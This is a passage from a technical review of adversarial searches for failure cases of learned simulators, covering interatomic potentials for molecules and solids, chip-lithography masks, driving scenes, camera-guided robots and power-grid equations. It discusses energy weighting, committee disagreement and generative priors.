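2. Take a geometry from the data and displace its atoms slightly at random.
3. Follow the gradient of the objective uphill for a fixed number of steps.
4. Where needed, drop near-duplicates and geometries on which the networks already agree about as well as on their training data.
5. Compute the true energies and forces of the remaining geometries, add them to the data, and start again.

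Taking the logarithm of the objective shows what the weight does:

$$\ln\bigl(p\,\sigma_F^2\bigr)=\ln\sigma_F^2-\frac{\bar E}{kT}-\ln Q .$$

The search accepts a rise of $\Delta E$ in predicted energy only if the variance grows by a factor of more than $e^{\Delta E/kT}$, so there is no hard boundary. The temperature need not match the one at which the molecule will later be simulated, so $kT$ can be adjusted to loosen or tighten the restriction. A high $kT$ lets the search into strained, unlikely geometries, and a low one keeps it near the energy minima.

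### A double well with one known side

Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues first tried the method on an artificial landscape with two coordinates,

$$E(x,y)=10x^4-10x^2+2x+4y^2 .$$

Along the line $y=0$, the slope $40x^3-20x+2$ is zero at three points. These are a deep well at $x\approx-0.75$ with energy −3.96, a shallow well at $x\approx0.65$ with energy −1.14, and a pass between them at $x\approx0.10$ with energy 0.10. The first training set came from up to 800 random points, of which only those with energy below −2 were kept. All of these lie in the deep well, between $x=-1$ and $x\approx-0.38$, and judging by the area of that region there should be about 60 of them. The networks trained on them predicted a landscape with a single well.

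The true energies give the weight of any point relative to the bottom of the deep well. For the bottom of the shallow well, this weight is $e^{-(-1.14+3.96)/kT}=e^{-2.82/kT}$.

| | $kT=5$ | $kT=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Weight at the bottom of the shallow well | 0.57 | 0.004 |
| Weight at the top of the pass | 0.44 | 0.0003 |
| Work needed to push a particle over the pass | 4.1 | 4.1 |

Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues used $kT=5$. At that setting, the search favors the shallow well once the variance there is about 1.8 times the variance at the bottom of the deep one. At $kT=0.5$, the variance would have to be about 280 times as large, and a search could easily stop at a mild disagreement at the edge of the known well and miss every error in the shallow one.

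The last row of the table doesn't depend on the temperature. Moving the particle slowly from the bottom of the deep well to the pass takes work equal to the energy difference, $0.10-(-3.96)\approx4.1$, and beyond the pass the particle rolls down the other side by itself. A microscope tip dragging an atom across a surface can supply such a push, and so can a planner that chooses the forces. With such a push, a state with a weight of 0.004 is no harder to reach than one with a weight of 0.57. The Boltzmann weight describes a system that only heat disturbs, and lowering $kT$ makes the search miss states that a push would reach with certainty.

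*Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin, October 2026), a review of more than seventy studies, describes a simulation in which such a push made a large difference. Kulichenko and colleagues simulated acetylacetone, a molecule in which a proton can jump from one oxygen atom to another, and added an artificial force toward geometries where their networks disagreed. At 350 K, the proton jumped 90 times in half a nanosecond. In ordinary simulations, it never jumped at 350 K and jumped 48 times at 620 K.

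In the double-well test, the search found the second well and, after several rounds, reproduced both wells and the pass. Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues ran more than 100 loops from different starting points and compared them with a method that displaced known points at random. The random method collected more data, but its final median error was two to three times as large. Its points also had a median energy ten times as high, because many landed far up the steep outer walls.

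### Two real molecules

An ammonia molecule can turn inside out when its nitrogen atom passes through the plane of its three hydrogens. Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues trained networks on 78 slightly distorted geometries, none of them chosen to show this inversion, then added 30 geometries found by adversarial attacks in each round. The first networks underestimated the energy barrier to inversion by about 1 kcal/mol. After one round of attacks, the error was less than 0.25 kcal/mol.

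They then tested the networks on 100 rollouts of 5 picoseconds at each of six temperatures from 500 to 1,000 K. A trajectory failed if two hydrogens came closer than 0.80 Å or moved more than 2.55 Å apart, or if the predicted energy fell below that of the most stable geometry, which is physically impossible. Every trajectory from the first networks failed. After two rounds of attacks, 83 percent of trajectories were stable, compared with 63 percent for networks trained on random distortions.

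These attacks used a $kT$ of 20 kcal/mol, about 34 times its value at room temperature. This corresponds to roughly 10,000 K, ten times the temperature of the hottest test run. A geometry 20 kcal/mol above the most stable one has a weight of 0.37 at this setting and about $2\times10^{-15}$ at room temperature. Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues chose the high value so that the disagreement, rather than the temperature, would limit the search. The stability results therefore come from a very loose energy restriction and don't show that a realistic temperature would have worked as well. In later rounds, the high setting allowed the search to squeeze the hydrogen atoms together.

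The second molecule, alanine dipeptide, is a small model of a protein chain, and its shape depends mainly on two angles of rotation around bonds, $\varphi$ and $\psi$. An attack on all the atom positions, with a $kT$ of 3, added about 20 percent to the training data without making the simulations any more stable. To rotate part of a molecule, many atoms have to move together along arcs. Moving them one by one in straight lines stretches the bonds, which raises the energy, and the energy weight then pulls the search back. Most of the molecule's other shapes are ordinary at room temperature, so the search missed real failures by combining straight steps with an energy weight.

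Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues therefore let the search change only the two angles, while the rest of the molecule moved rigidly with them. After seven rounds of 50 attacks, simulations stayed stable for much longer. The team discarded geometries with energies above 200 kcal/mol because these extreme values make the rest harder to fit. As a result, the networks failed in simulations that started near $\varphi=\psi=0$, where the rigid rotation pushes atoms into each other.

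They argue that this hardly matters, because the networks learned a high energy barrier around the region that no ordinary simulation would cross. This is convincing for a molecule at 300 K. At 200 kcal/mol a real molecule would break first, and their reference for this molecule was a classical force field, whose fixed formulas cannot describe breaking bonds. But the molecule can have the same two angles at a lower energy if it bends elsewhere as it turns. A limit on rigidly turned copies may therefore remove more shapes than the high energies justify, and the experiments do not test whether it does near $\varphi=\psi=0$.

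### When the network misjudges the energy

The networks predict the energy in the weight $p$, so the restriction relies on the same simulator that the search is supposed to test. This is also true of later versions. *Uncertainty-biased molecular dynamics for learning uniformly accurate interatomic potentials* (2023) gives the same formula, with the predicted energy in the exponent.

If the true energy of a geometry is $E$ and the networks predict $\bar E$, the weight is wrong by the factor

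$$\frac{p_{\text{predicted}}}{p_{\text{true}}}=e^{(E-\bar E)/kT}.$$

When the networks overestimate the energy, the weight is too small and the search avoids a real state. This happens at first in the double well. Extending the deep well as a parabola gives an energy of about +43 at the bottom of the shallow well, where the true energy is −1.14. At $kT=5$, the weight there is then 0.00008 instead of 0.57. The search needs several rounds to reach the shallow well, and each round adds true energies at the edge of the known region.

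When the networks underestimate the energy, the weight is too large and an impossible geometry passes the filter. Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues saw this in a one-dimensional version of their test, with $E(x)=5x^4-10x^2+1.5x$. In two of the rounds, the networks predicted negative energies far outside the training data, where the true energy rises steeply, and the objective grew without limit in that direction. For example, the true energy at $x=2$ is 43, so if the networks predicted −20 there, the weight at $kT=5$ would be about 300,000 times too large.

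Lowering $kT$ makes this worse. At $kT=0.5$, the same energy error inflates the weight by a factor of about $10^{55}$. A low $kT$ restricts the search most tightly when the predicted energies are right, but it also drives the search hardest into regions where they are far too low. Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues stopped the runaway search by fixing the number of search steps, which in effect limits how far it can move from the data.

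Researchers call such a region a hole. *Optimal Autonomous MLIP Dataset Building* (Fletcher, Bartók and Pártay, 2025) defines holes as places where a model assigns unfeasibly low energies to structures, typically ones with atoms impossibly close together. The usual cause is missing data. Atoms repel each other strongly at short range, so simulations rarely bring them close, and a network trained without such examples may not predict the repulsion. In the extreme case, according to *PET-MAD, a lightweight universal interatomic potential for advanced materials modeling* (2025), two atoms merge into a single point. PET-MAD's developers added training geometries with close atoms instead of building the repulsion into the network.

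No real material can occupy a hole, but a hole can still matter, depending on the algorithm that uses the potential. In *Benchmarking empirical and machine-learned interatomic potentials using phase diagram predictions for Lead* (2026), one potential had holes in which a few atoms sat 1.3 to 1.7 Å apart, while neighbours in solid lead are about 3.5 Å apart. Thermal sampling of the model never entered these holes, so the researchers judge them thermodynamically irrelevant. But when they started from high-temperature structures and let an optimizer lower the energy, many of the runs ended in a hole, much as the turbulence simulator's own rollouts led it into impossible flows. A different optimizer produced fewer such structures. The holes were local energy minima above the energy of the best crystal, so a test for energies below the ground state, as in the ammonia runs, would not detect them.

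Potentials can also misjudge the energies of physically possible geometries. *Accelerating the Training and Improving the Reliability of Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (Kang, Purcell and colleagues, 2024) trained potentials for 112 solids. All of them reached errors below 1 meV per atom on held-out data, but ten had wrong energy landscapes. At 300 K, copper iodide occasionally forms a defect spontaneously, which cuts its heat conductivity by a factor of 3.5. The first potential for copper iodide had no energy minimum for this defect, which never appeared in 30 one-nanosecond simulations. For silver gallium selenide, the potential wrongly predicted a defect state that DFT places at a very unfavourable energy.

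Kang and colleagues choose new training geometries with a rule similar to the energy-weighted attack. The rule multiplies a term that favors high disagreement by a penalty on predicted energy, which starts one standard deviation above the average energy of ordinary thermal motion. Candidates come from simulations with the potential itself. The method repaired both materials, but for silver gallium selenide only the version that measured disagreement in the largest force worked. The versions based on the total energy or on the overall strength of the unusual motion never reached the invented state in their simulations, so they could not correct it. The repair also raised the average error on held-out data, because the network had to fit a region far from the ordinary state.

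### Short distances that are real

Holes usually contain atoms that are too close together, so a minimum distance between atoms can exclude many of them. Fletcher and colleagues could not use one for magnesium because they wanted a single potential for pressures from 0 to 600 GPa, about six million atmospheres. At the high end of that range, atoms come very close together, and a distance rule based on ordinary magnesium would exclude genuine states.

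Neighbouring atoms in ordinary magnesium are about 3.2 Å apart. If pressure squeezes the metal to a third of its volume, every distance shrinks by a factor of the cube root of three, to about 2.2 Å. A rule that rejects any structure with atoms closer than 2.5 Å would remove no crystal at ordinary pressure but every crystal at this one.

An energy weight has the same difficulty, because compression raises the energy. At a fixed pressure $P$, the correct weight uses the enthalpy,

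$$H=E+PV,$$

where $V$ is the volume. At 100 GPa, a volume smaller by one cubic ångström per atom lowers the second term by 0.62 eV, or 24 times $kT$ at room temperature. A weight with $E$ alone treats a compressed crystal as hopelessly improbable, although at that pressure it is the most stable state. Pressure is an outside push like the one in the double well, except that a correct formula for it exists.

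Fletcher and colleagues explored the landscape with nested sampling. The method starts with many random arrangements of 16 atoms in a box. It repeatedly removes the one with the highest enthalpy and replaces it with a randomly altered copy of another, so the set moves from gas-like states toward crystals. The search is thorough, so it is good at finding holes, and once it finds one, states in the hole dominate the rest of the run because their enthalpy is so low. Training on these states does not fix the problem, because the DFT calculations usually fail when atoms overlap that much. A state in a hole may therefore not even be solver-compatible.

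They therefore rejected every move to an arrangement on which a committee of models disagreed by more than 62.5 meV per atom. The disagreement reached about 10 eV per atom in the holes, 160 times the limit and much higher than for any genuine phase at any pressure. In the first round with this rule, they ran the sampling at 39 pressures and gave only the last arrangement of each run to DFT. After they had retrained the model twice, the holes no longer appeared in their runs and they could drop the rule. Sampling with the model then produced practically the same crystals with or without the rule.

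In their adversarial search, Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues look for large disagreement, whereas Fletcher and colleagues treat it as a boundary that the sampling may approach but not cross. New data at the boundary then push it outward. In any one round, the sampling cannot reach a real but unfamiliar phase beyond the boundary, so the method relies on later rounds to find it. Fletcher and colleagues warn that they cannot guarantee that all holes are gone, and that more samples, a larger box, other conditions or a more flexible model might reveal others.

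A rule based on chemical bonds can go wrong in a similar way. *Global properties of the energy landscape* (2025) compares the landscapes that several networks learned for small molecules. It counts a structure as unphysical if its pattern of bonds differs from that of the most stable structure, or if a hydrogen atom has more than one bond. The count is useful for a molecule that is supposed to stay intact. But a rearrangement of the same atoms can be a real compound, so for a potential that has to describe reactions, the bond-pattern criterion would wrongly reject some real structures. The study also found that networks trained on extra data from across a molecule's landscape had more of the structures it counts as unphysical.

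### How well disagreement measures error

Even with perfect energies, the search would maximize disagreement and not error. Cezar, Bodenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Learning atomic forces from uncertainty-calibrated adversarial attacks*, checked how the two compare on attacked geometries. Their method, CAGO, trains a committee of networks and uses held-out data to fit a correction,

$$\sigma_{\text{cal}}=a\,\hat\sigma^{\,b},$$

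where $\hat\sigma$ is the raw disagreement and $a$ and $b$ are chosen so that the corrected value matches the typical size of the real errors. The search then looks for a geometry whose corrected disagreement equals a target $\Delta$ that the user sets, by minimizing the sum of $(\sigma_{\text{cal}}-\Delta)^2$ over all atoms.

A test on liquid water used another, more thoroughly trained network as the reference, so that every prediction could be checked with little compute. Without the correction, the real errors were about twice the target. With it, they were close to the target up to about 200 meV/Å and larger than the target beyond that, because the held-out data contain few errors that large to fit the correction to. A good correction required about ten networks, although three were enough to run the search.

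The moderate target replaces the energy weight as the main restriction. It keeps the search near the known data, since a geometry with an enormous error scores as badly as one with none. As a result, CAGO needs little training data. In tests that started from a single snapshot of 64 water molecules and used DFT as the reference, one type of network became stable in all its two-nanosecond simulations after about 80 training structures. Another type needed about 220 with the target at 200 meV/Å and 350 with the target at 100 meV/Å. CAGO is unsuitable for finding out how wrong the network can be, because it deliberately stops short of the worst case.

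Cezar and colleagues still needed a few hard limits. They discarded structures with very large forces and any in which two atoms were closer than 0.75 Å. The distance limit excludes hydrogen molecules, whose atoms are 0.74 Å apart. This does no harm in ordinary water at 300 K, where hydrogen molecules do not form, but it would remove a real product in water under strong radiation, which produces hydrogen gas.

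Calibration cannot correct an error that all the networks share. Cezar and colleagues note that the members of a committee may all agree on a wrong answer. Liu, Wang and Shen (2026) later found many such cases in *Local topology hallucinations in universal machine-learned interatomic potentials*, which examined MACE, CHGNet and M3GNet, three widely used potentials trained on a large part of the periodic table. They tested the potentials on whether a crystal is stable against a small shift of its atoms in a given direction. The crystal is stable if the energy rises on both sides, which means the curvature is positive. If the energy falls, the curvature is negative and the atoms move away from their original positions.

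| Prediction | DFT agreed |
|---|---|
| Two of three potentials: stable | 55 of 57 |
| Two of three potentials: unstable | 5 of 56 |
| All three potentials: stable | 15 of 15 |
| All three potentials: unstable | 5 of 14 |

Because Liu and colleagues chose the directions so that many would have a predicted instability, these numbers are not failure rates for crystals in general. They do show that, for a particular kind of question, agreement among three different architectures can be almost no evidence that they are right. A search that maximizes disagreement doesn't favor these states, so it tends to miss these failures. Weighting by energy doesn't help, because the networks wrongly assign low energies to the shifted positions.

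Following the false instabilities led to spurious states. In a compound of lithium, germanium and sulfur, MACE predicted two stable arrangements separated by a low energy barrier, but DFT moved both to the same energy minimum. In a wider test, nine of ten such arrangements relaxed back to the minimum where the search had started. A fourth potential, SevenNet-Omni, avoided all three of the false instabilities the team tested it on. Adding it to the committee would have created the disagreement that the search needs, but nobody can know in advance which network will disagree with the others.

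Chepkasov and colleagues reach a similar judgment about the field. Choosing training data by uncertainty often cuts reference calculations tenfold. But several recent comparisons found that disagreement correlates only weakly with the true error, and reliable calibration on new candidate geometries, where it matters most, remains largely unsolved. Methods that select only uncertain geometries have picked extreme or distorted ones, and in at least one case random sampling produced a better potential.

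One response is to search directly for violations of physical expectations, as the automated agent in *MLIP Detective* (Okuno, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2026) does. The agent proposes ways a potential might break physical rules, tests them with simulations that need little compute, and passes the most suspicious cases to human experts. It found that, for some molecules containing oxygen or fluorine, the potential MACE-MPA-0 predicts a higher energy when the molecule is attached to a surface and fully relaxed than when the two are apart.

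Another is to spend a little on the reference solver. For a predicted instability along a direction $u$, Liu and colleagues shift the atoms by a small distance $h$ each way, compute the DFT forces $F$ at both positions and estimate the curvature as

$$k\approx\frac{\bigl(F(x-hu)-F(x+hu)\bigr)\cdot u}{2h}.$$

On 18 new crystals this took 36 calculations instead of the 780 needed for a complete map of the curvatures, and it showed that nine of twelve predicted instabilities were false. The test covers only small displacements. In one follow-up, DFT had found the crystal stable along one direction, but a larger displacement in that direction led to a different stable state that also exists in DFT.

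## Chip layouts and traffic scenes: searching inside a generative model

Physics supplies a formula for how likely each state of a group of atoms is, but there is no such formula for which circuit patterns an engineer would draw or how drivers behave at a crowded junction. There are plenty of examples of both, so a generative model, a network that produces new examples resembling its training data, can be used in place of the missing rules. A search restricted to the model's outputs needs no written constraints, but what it can find depends on the training examples and on how faithfully the model reproduces them.

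### Searching the input of a generator

A generator $G$ is a network that turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an output. During training each number in $z$ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the training adjusts $G$ until its outputs resemble the examples. An adversarial search then changes $z$ and leaves $G$ alone:

1. Draw a random $z$, or find the $z$ that reproduces a known example.
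2. Compute the candidate $x=G(z)$ and its score $C(x)$, which is the learned simulator's error or a stand-in for it.
3. Move $z$ uphill on $\lambda\,C(G(z))+\ln p(z)$. Since $\ln p(z)$ is $-\lVert z\rVert^2/2$ plus a constant, the step is
$$z \leftarrow z+\eta\,\bigl(\lambda J^{\mathsf T}\nabla C(x)-z\bigr),$$
where $J$ is the derivative of $G$ and $\eta$ the step size.
4. If $z$ has become longer than a chosen limit $\rho$, shrink it back to length $\rho$.
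5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then run the reference solver on $G(z)$ and keep the case if the simulator is wrong there.

The factor $J^{\mathsf T}$ discards every part of the gradient that would lead away from the generator's outputs. For example, an ideal generator for the pendulum, trained on swings of less than 30 degrees, might compute an angle $\theta=12^\circ\times z_1$ and a rate of turn $\omega=z_2$, and return the state $(\sin\theta,-\cos\theta,\omega\cos\theta,\omega\sin\theta)$. Every output then has a rod of exactly 1 m, without anyone having to specify that length.

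The weight $\lambda$ determines how much extra error justifies an unusual state. Moving $z_1$ from 2 to 3 lowers $\ln p(z)$ by 2.5, so the search makes that move only if the error rises by more than $2.5/\lambda$. With $\lambda$ near zero the search returns $z=0$, the pendulum hanging at rest, and with a very large $\lambda$ it returns the worst output that $G$ can produce, however odd. The limit $\rho$ is a hard bound, and at $\rho=3$ the search never goes beyond 36 degrees. The upright position needs $z_1=15$, which lowers $\ln p(z)$ by 112.5, so either rule can keep the search from reaching it, although the motor can get there in seven half-swings. Dropping both rules may not help, because a real generator had no training inputs near $z_1=15$ and might return a broken rod.

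When $z$ has many entries, a limit on the length of the vector still allows very unusual inputs, for the same reason that GenCast's noise budget does. If $z$ has 512 entries, a limit of 24 accepts nearly every ordinary draw, but it also lets the search move 24 units in a single direction, where an ordinary draw extends only about 1.

### Steering a diffusion model

Diffusion models, such as GenCast, start from noise and remove it step by step. To train one, its designers take real examples $x$, mix in noise $\epsilon$ to varying degrees,

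$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

and teach a network $\epsilon_\theta$ to predict the noise. The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows, so the last state $x_T$ is almost pure noise. A search can bend the way back toward failures:

1. Start from pure noise $x_T$.
2. Estimate the clean example behind the current state, $\tilde x_0=\bigl(x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\bigr)/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$.
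3. Compute the gradient, with respect to $x_t$, of the simulator's error $E(\tilde x_0)$.
4. Draw the next state,
$$x_{t-1}=A_t\tilde x_0+C_tx_t+\lambda\sigma_t^2\,\nabla E(\tilde x_0)+\sigma_t\xi,$$
where $\xi$ is fresh noise and the noise schedule fixes $A_t$, $C_t$ and $\sigma_t$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no noise is left, then run the reference solver on the result.

With $\lambda=0$, the procedure draws ordinary samples from the model's distribution $p(x)$. With a positive $\lambda$, it draws approximately from

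$$p(x)\,e^{\lambda E(x)},$$

rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. It is approximate because in the early steps $\tilde x_0$ is a blur of many possible examples, and the error at a blur says little about the error at any of them. The formula is that of the energy-weighted search on molecules, with a learned density in place of the Boltzmann factor, but the result is a spread of samples rather than a single peak.

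If one state's error is higher than another's by $\Delta E$, steering multiplies its odds relative to the other by $e^{\lambda\Delta E}$. A higher-error state that starts out a thousand times rarer becomes equally common at $\lambda\Delta E=6.9$. If $p$ is bell-shaped and the error rises linearly, steering shifts the curve without changing its shape. For example, if the pendulum's angles have a standard deviation of 12 degrees and the error grows by 0.1 per degree, the centre moves by $0.1\times12^2=14.4$ degrees per unit of $\lambda$ and reaches the upright position at $\lambda=12.5$. However, a state with zero probability under the model still has zero probability at any $\lambda$.

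### Chip layouts

To print a circuit, a machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating, the resist. The light intensity on the wafer is approximately

$$I=\sum_k\alpha_k\,\lvert h_k\otimes M\rvert^2,$$

where $M$ is the mask, the $h_k$ are blurring patterns set by the optics, $\otimes$ applies the blur, and the $\alpha_k$ are weights. The resist responds wherever $I$ passes a threshold, so a slight change in the mask can decide whether two neighbouring wires merge. Rigorous simulation takes seconds to minutes per mask, and neural networks cut that nearly a thousandfold.

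Liu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *An Adversarial Active Sampling-based Data Augmentation Framework for Manufacturable Chip Design*, searched for masks that such a network gets wrong. Their method, LADA, avoids ordinary pixel attacks because legalization, the clean-up step a mask must pass before anyone can make it, removed the adversarial noise the team added and restored the original mask. A pendulum solver that converts its input to an angle removes a wrong rod length in the same way.

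They used a program to draw 2,000 layouts of rectangular shapes by rules similar to those of the test layouts. Industrial software then took hours per layout to adjust the mask edges to compensate for optical blur, and a lithography simulator computed each printed result in seconds. The team trained both the learned simulator and the generator, a StyleGAN2, on these 2,000 masks. The generator takes a style input $z$, which controls large features, and a noise input, which controls fine detail. A small add-on network uses the learned simulator's internal values to predict the error in the simulator's output, so the search can look for inputs with high predicted error without running the reference solver.

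In each of the search's 16 rounds, the solver labelled 2,000 new masks and the learned simulator trained on them. The error in the table is 100 percent minus the overlap between the predicted and the true printed area, on ten layouts from a 2013 design contest.

| New training masks | Test error |
|---|---|
| None | 5.64% |
| From the original drawing program | 3.65% |
| Random outputs of the generator | 2.86% |
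| Style chosen for the simulator's uncertainty | 2.68% |
| Noise chosen to change the simulator's output most | 2.68% |
| Noise chosen for high predicted error | 1.85% |
| Style chosen for high predicted error | 1.78% |

The searches that tried to maximize uncertainty or change in output barely beat random sampling, which fits Sun's finding that attacks on $\mathcal L_1$ can miss the simulator's real errors. Searching for high predicted error worked much better. With only ten test layouts, the difference between 1.85 and 1.78 is not meaningful, but the drop from 2.86 is large.

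The evidence for realism is thinner. Liu and colleagues rely on the generator to keep masks in distribution, and in their preprint they do not report how many generated masks would survive legalization, the step that erased the pixel attacks. They also do not report the error on the masks they found, only the improvement after training on them. They penalize unlikely $z$, but StyleGAN2's published code rescales $z$ to a fixed length before using it. If they kept that step, the penalty on the style input could not change which mask was best. A later version appeared as Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Active Sampling-Based Data Augmentation Framework for AI-Assisted Lithography Modeling*. Two of LADA's designers later wrote that its masks made the simulator fail while keeping the characteristics of real designs.

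That account comes from *Deep Physics Prior for First Order Inverse Optimization* (Yang, Azizzadenesheli and Ren, 2025), which recovers an input from its result, for example the permeability of a rock from the pressure in it, by following gradients through a learned simulator. The search finds the simulator's errors even though that isn't its aim, because a wrong prediction that matches the target scores as well as a right one. On rocks with smoothly varying permeability, an unrestricted search ended with a relative error of 0.876. Starting from a generative model's output reduced the error to 0.134, and searching inside a generator with a penalty on $\lVert q\rVert^2$, where $q$ corresponds to $z$, reduced it to 0.023. When each point of the rock could have only one of two permeabilities, the unrestricted search did far less harm, with an error of 0.052 against 0.011.

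Yang and colleagues also derive a bound on how far the response of the recovered input $\hat a$ is from the target:

$$\mathcal L(\hat a)\le\mathcal L(a^*)+L_F\,\epsilon_G+2\epsilon_F.$$

Here $a^*$ is the best possible input, $\epsilon_G$ is how closely the generator can approximate it, $L_F$ limits how fast the simulator's output changes, and $\epsilon_F$ is the simulator's largest error on anything the generator produces. As stated, the bound also requires the simulator to be accurate at $a^*$, which may lie outside the generator's range. The bound is useful here because of $\epsilon_F$, which an adversarial search over $z$ without a penalty estimates from below. The search covers every state a designer can reach if the designer proposes only outputs of the same generator, but it gives no protection for other inputs.

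### Traffic scenes

Developers of self-driving cars need dangerous traffic scenes to test their software, but recorded driving contains few. The search for such scenes targets a driving planner instead of a learned simulator, but it faces the same question of which scenes are physically realizable. In *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) identify two weaknesses in diffusion models trained on driving logs. The models favour common motion because near-collisions are rare in the data, and small inconsistencies accumulate during denoising until a car makes a physically impossible turn.

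Their method, OMEGA, leaves the trained model as it is and corrects the clean estimate $\tilde x_0$ at every denoising step. The corrected estimate $\hat x_0$ solves

$$\max_x\ \lambda_t\,r(x)-\frac{A_t^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\lVert x-\tilde x_0\rVert^2\quad\text{with}\quad\lVert x-\tilde x_0\rVert\le\sqrt{2\kappa_t}\,\frac{\sigma_t}{\lvert A_t\rvert},\quad h(x)=0,\quad g(x)\le0 .$$

The objective $r$ rewards preferences such as smooth motion. The equations $h(x)=0$ enforce the mechanics of a vehicle, and the inequalities $g(x)\le0$ keep cars on the road and away from each other. The quadratic term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the corrected denoising step departs from the model's own, and $\kappa_t$ is its upper limit. Because the permitted distance is proportional to $\sigma_t$, the method can rearrange a scene while it is still mostly noise but can change it very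 little near the end. Li and colleagues first shape each vehicle's whole path, then refine the scene frame by frame so that the vehicles react to one another.

OMEGA was tested on Nexus, a generator trained on the nuPlan driving logs. A scene counts as valid if it has no collisions, no vehicles off the road and no impossible motion.

| Scenes | Collision | Off road | Possible motion | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
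| Real recordings | 13.6% | 0% | 81.2% | 71.7% |
| Nexus alone | 43.1% | 40.1% | 88.6% | 32.4% |
| Nexus with projection or clipping | 49.1% | 11.6% | 50.3% | 26.1% |
| OMEGA without the KL limit | 63.4% | 46.4% | 52.0% | 18.2% |
| OMEGA | 17.4% | 10.4% | 91.9% | 72.3% |

Projection worked well for incompressible flow but badly here. Although it kept more cars on the road, it made their motion unrealistic, because clipping a path at the kerb leaves a kink that no car could steer. Constraints without the KL limit did worse than no constraints, so they cannot replace the learned prior. On Waymo's driving data, which Nexus had not trained on, OMEGA raised the share of valid scenes from 61.7 to 82.0 percent.

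In the first row, more than a quarter of the real scenes fail the test. Collisions appear in 14 percent of the real scenes, more than ordinary traffic would produce, so much of the failure is probably due to errors in the recorded positions and outlines of the vehicles. OMEGA's scenes pass the motion test more often than the real ones do. The valid share therefore doesn't measure how many scenes are possible, and a search confined to valid scenes would exclude many that took place.

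A rule against collisions would remove the crashes that a safety test is meant to find. OMEGA's adversarial version therefore treats the scene as a game between the tested car and an attacking car. The tested car obeys its constraints, including one on avoiding collisions. The attacker maximizes its own realism minus a multiple of the tested car's score, and whenever the avoidance constraint limits the tested car, the attacker moves in the direction that tightens it. The constraint applies only where the tested car would be responsible for avoiding the collision, so the attacker gains little by driving into the back of the tested car.

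The tested car was within three seconds of a collision in 2.2 percent of frames in the recordings and 11.6 percent in the adversarial scenes. Li and colleagues also tested a very simple planner that holds its speed. Its at-fault collisions rose from 8.0 to 17.3 percent of scenes, while collisions that were not its fault fell from 10.4 to 6.3 percent. So the game added informative crashes and removed some uninformative ones. About 16 percent of the adversarial scenes still contained a vehicle off the road.

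### Camera images that mislead a robot

The price on unusual states can also depend on distance from a known example. Agarwal and Chinchali, in *Synthesizing Adversarial Visual Scenarios for Model-Based Robotic Control*, attacked robots that steer by camera. A network turns the image into waypoints, and a controller follows them at some cost $J$, which counts effort and deviation from the path. The image comes from the decoder of a variational autoencoder, a generator trained together with an encoder that maps each image back to its latent numbers. Writing $\nu$ for the latent numbers of a real image and $\bar\nu$ for those of the altered one, the search minimizes

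$$-J(\bar\nu)+\kappa\,\lVert\nu-\bar\nu\rVert^2 .$$

A larger $\kappa$ keeps the new scene closer to the old one but allows less harm. Since the score is the robot's cost, an image error that leaves the path unchanged doesn't affect it, and the search favors errors that change the path. Every step, including the controller, is differentiable, so the gradient of the cost can be computed with respect to the latent variables.

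In the published procedure, the search takes a fixed number of steps from each training image and keeps the scene with the highest $J$ along the way, regardless of the distance term. That term discourages the search from moving far, but it doesn't reject an implausible scene if the search reaches one, so a hard limit on distance would be safer.

Agarwal and Chinchali face the problem of $\mathcal L_2$ and $\mathcal L_3$ again when they label the scenes. They keep the original waypoints as the correct answer when a change only imitates different weather, but an offline planner can compute new ones when the correct path has moved. Retraining on the scenes improved control on unfamiliar test conditions by up to 36.2 percent compared with standard image augmentation. The tests covered two-dimensional navigation, a simulated robot arm and an aircraft taxiing along a runway, with night images as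 the unfamiliar condition for the aircraft. The retrained networks did about as well as the others on ordinary test images.

### Adding power-flow equations to a learned prior

Sometimes the equations are known but admit too much. An electrical grid must balance power at every connection point, and the balance equations can have several solutions. Suppose a generator at voltage 1 feeds a purely resistive load $P$ through a line of reactance $X$. The load's voltage $V$ and the phase angle $\delta$ then satisfy

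$$V=\cos\delta,\qquad PX=\tfrac12\sin2\delta .$$

For $PX=0.3$ there are two solutions, $V=0.95$ and $V=0.32$. Both satisfy the equations exactly, but the grid normally runs at 0.95. As the load grows, the solutions approach each other and meet at $V=0.71$ when $PX=0.5$. At higher loads no solution exists and the voltage collapses.

Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues (2025) combine the two kinds of knowledge in *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories*. Their function $\Phi(x)$ measures how far a state violates the equations and is zero when they all hold. After each denoising step of a diffusion model, their method, CARDIFF, moves the state a short way down the slope of $\Phi$. They use it to correct the output of a fast neural network on two standard test grids, with 14 and 30 connection points. On the smaller grid, the largest imbalance in active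 power fell from 111 to 14.5 MW. The largest imbalance in reactive power, the part that oscillates without doing work, fell from 327 to 20 MVAr. On the larger grid, the two imbalances fell by 82 and 86 percent.

The equations still do not hold exactly, since the 14.5 MW mismatch is over 5 percent of the small grid's standard demand of about 259 MW. A conventional solver gets the balance right in about 15 milliseconds, compared with 4.5 for CARDIFF, so on grids of this size an adversarial search could run the solver on every candidate. The prior is useful for choosing among balanced states, but it also steers the search away from some of them, because its training data came from a narrow range around normal operation. A learned simulator is likely to be least accurate near the collapse point, where a tiny increase in load changes the voltage a lot, and a search guided by this prior would seldom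 go there.

Dogoulis and colleagues tested the attack on a credit-scoring classifier whose inputs must obey six relations, such as one column depending on others. They alternated ordinary attack steps with denoising steps that also reduced violations of these relations.

| Attack | Classifier's remaining accuracy | Violation $\Phi$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient attack (PGD) | 46.6% | 29.9 |
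| Constrained attack CPGD | 51.4% | 14.3 |
| Constrained attack CAPGD | 30.8% | 157.8 |
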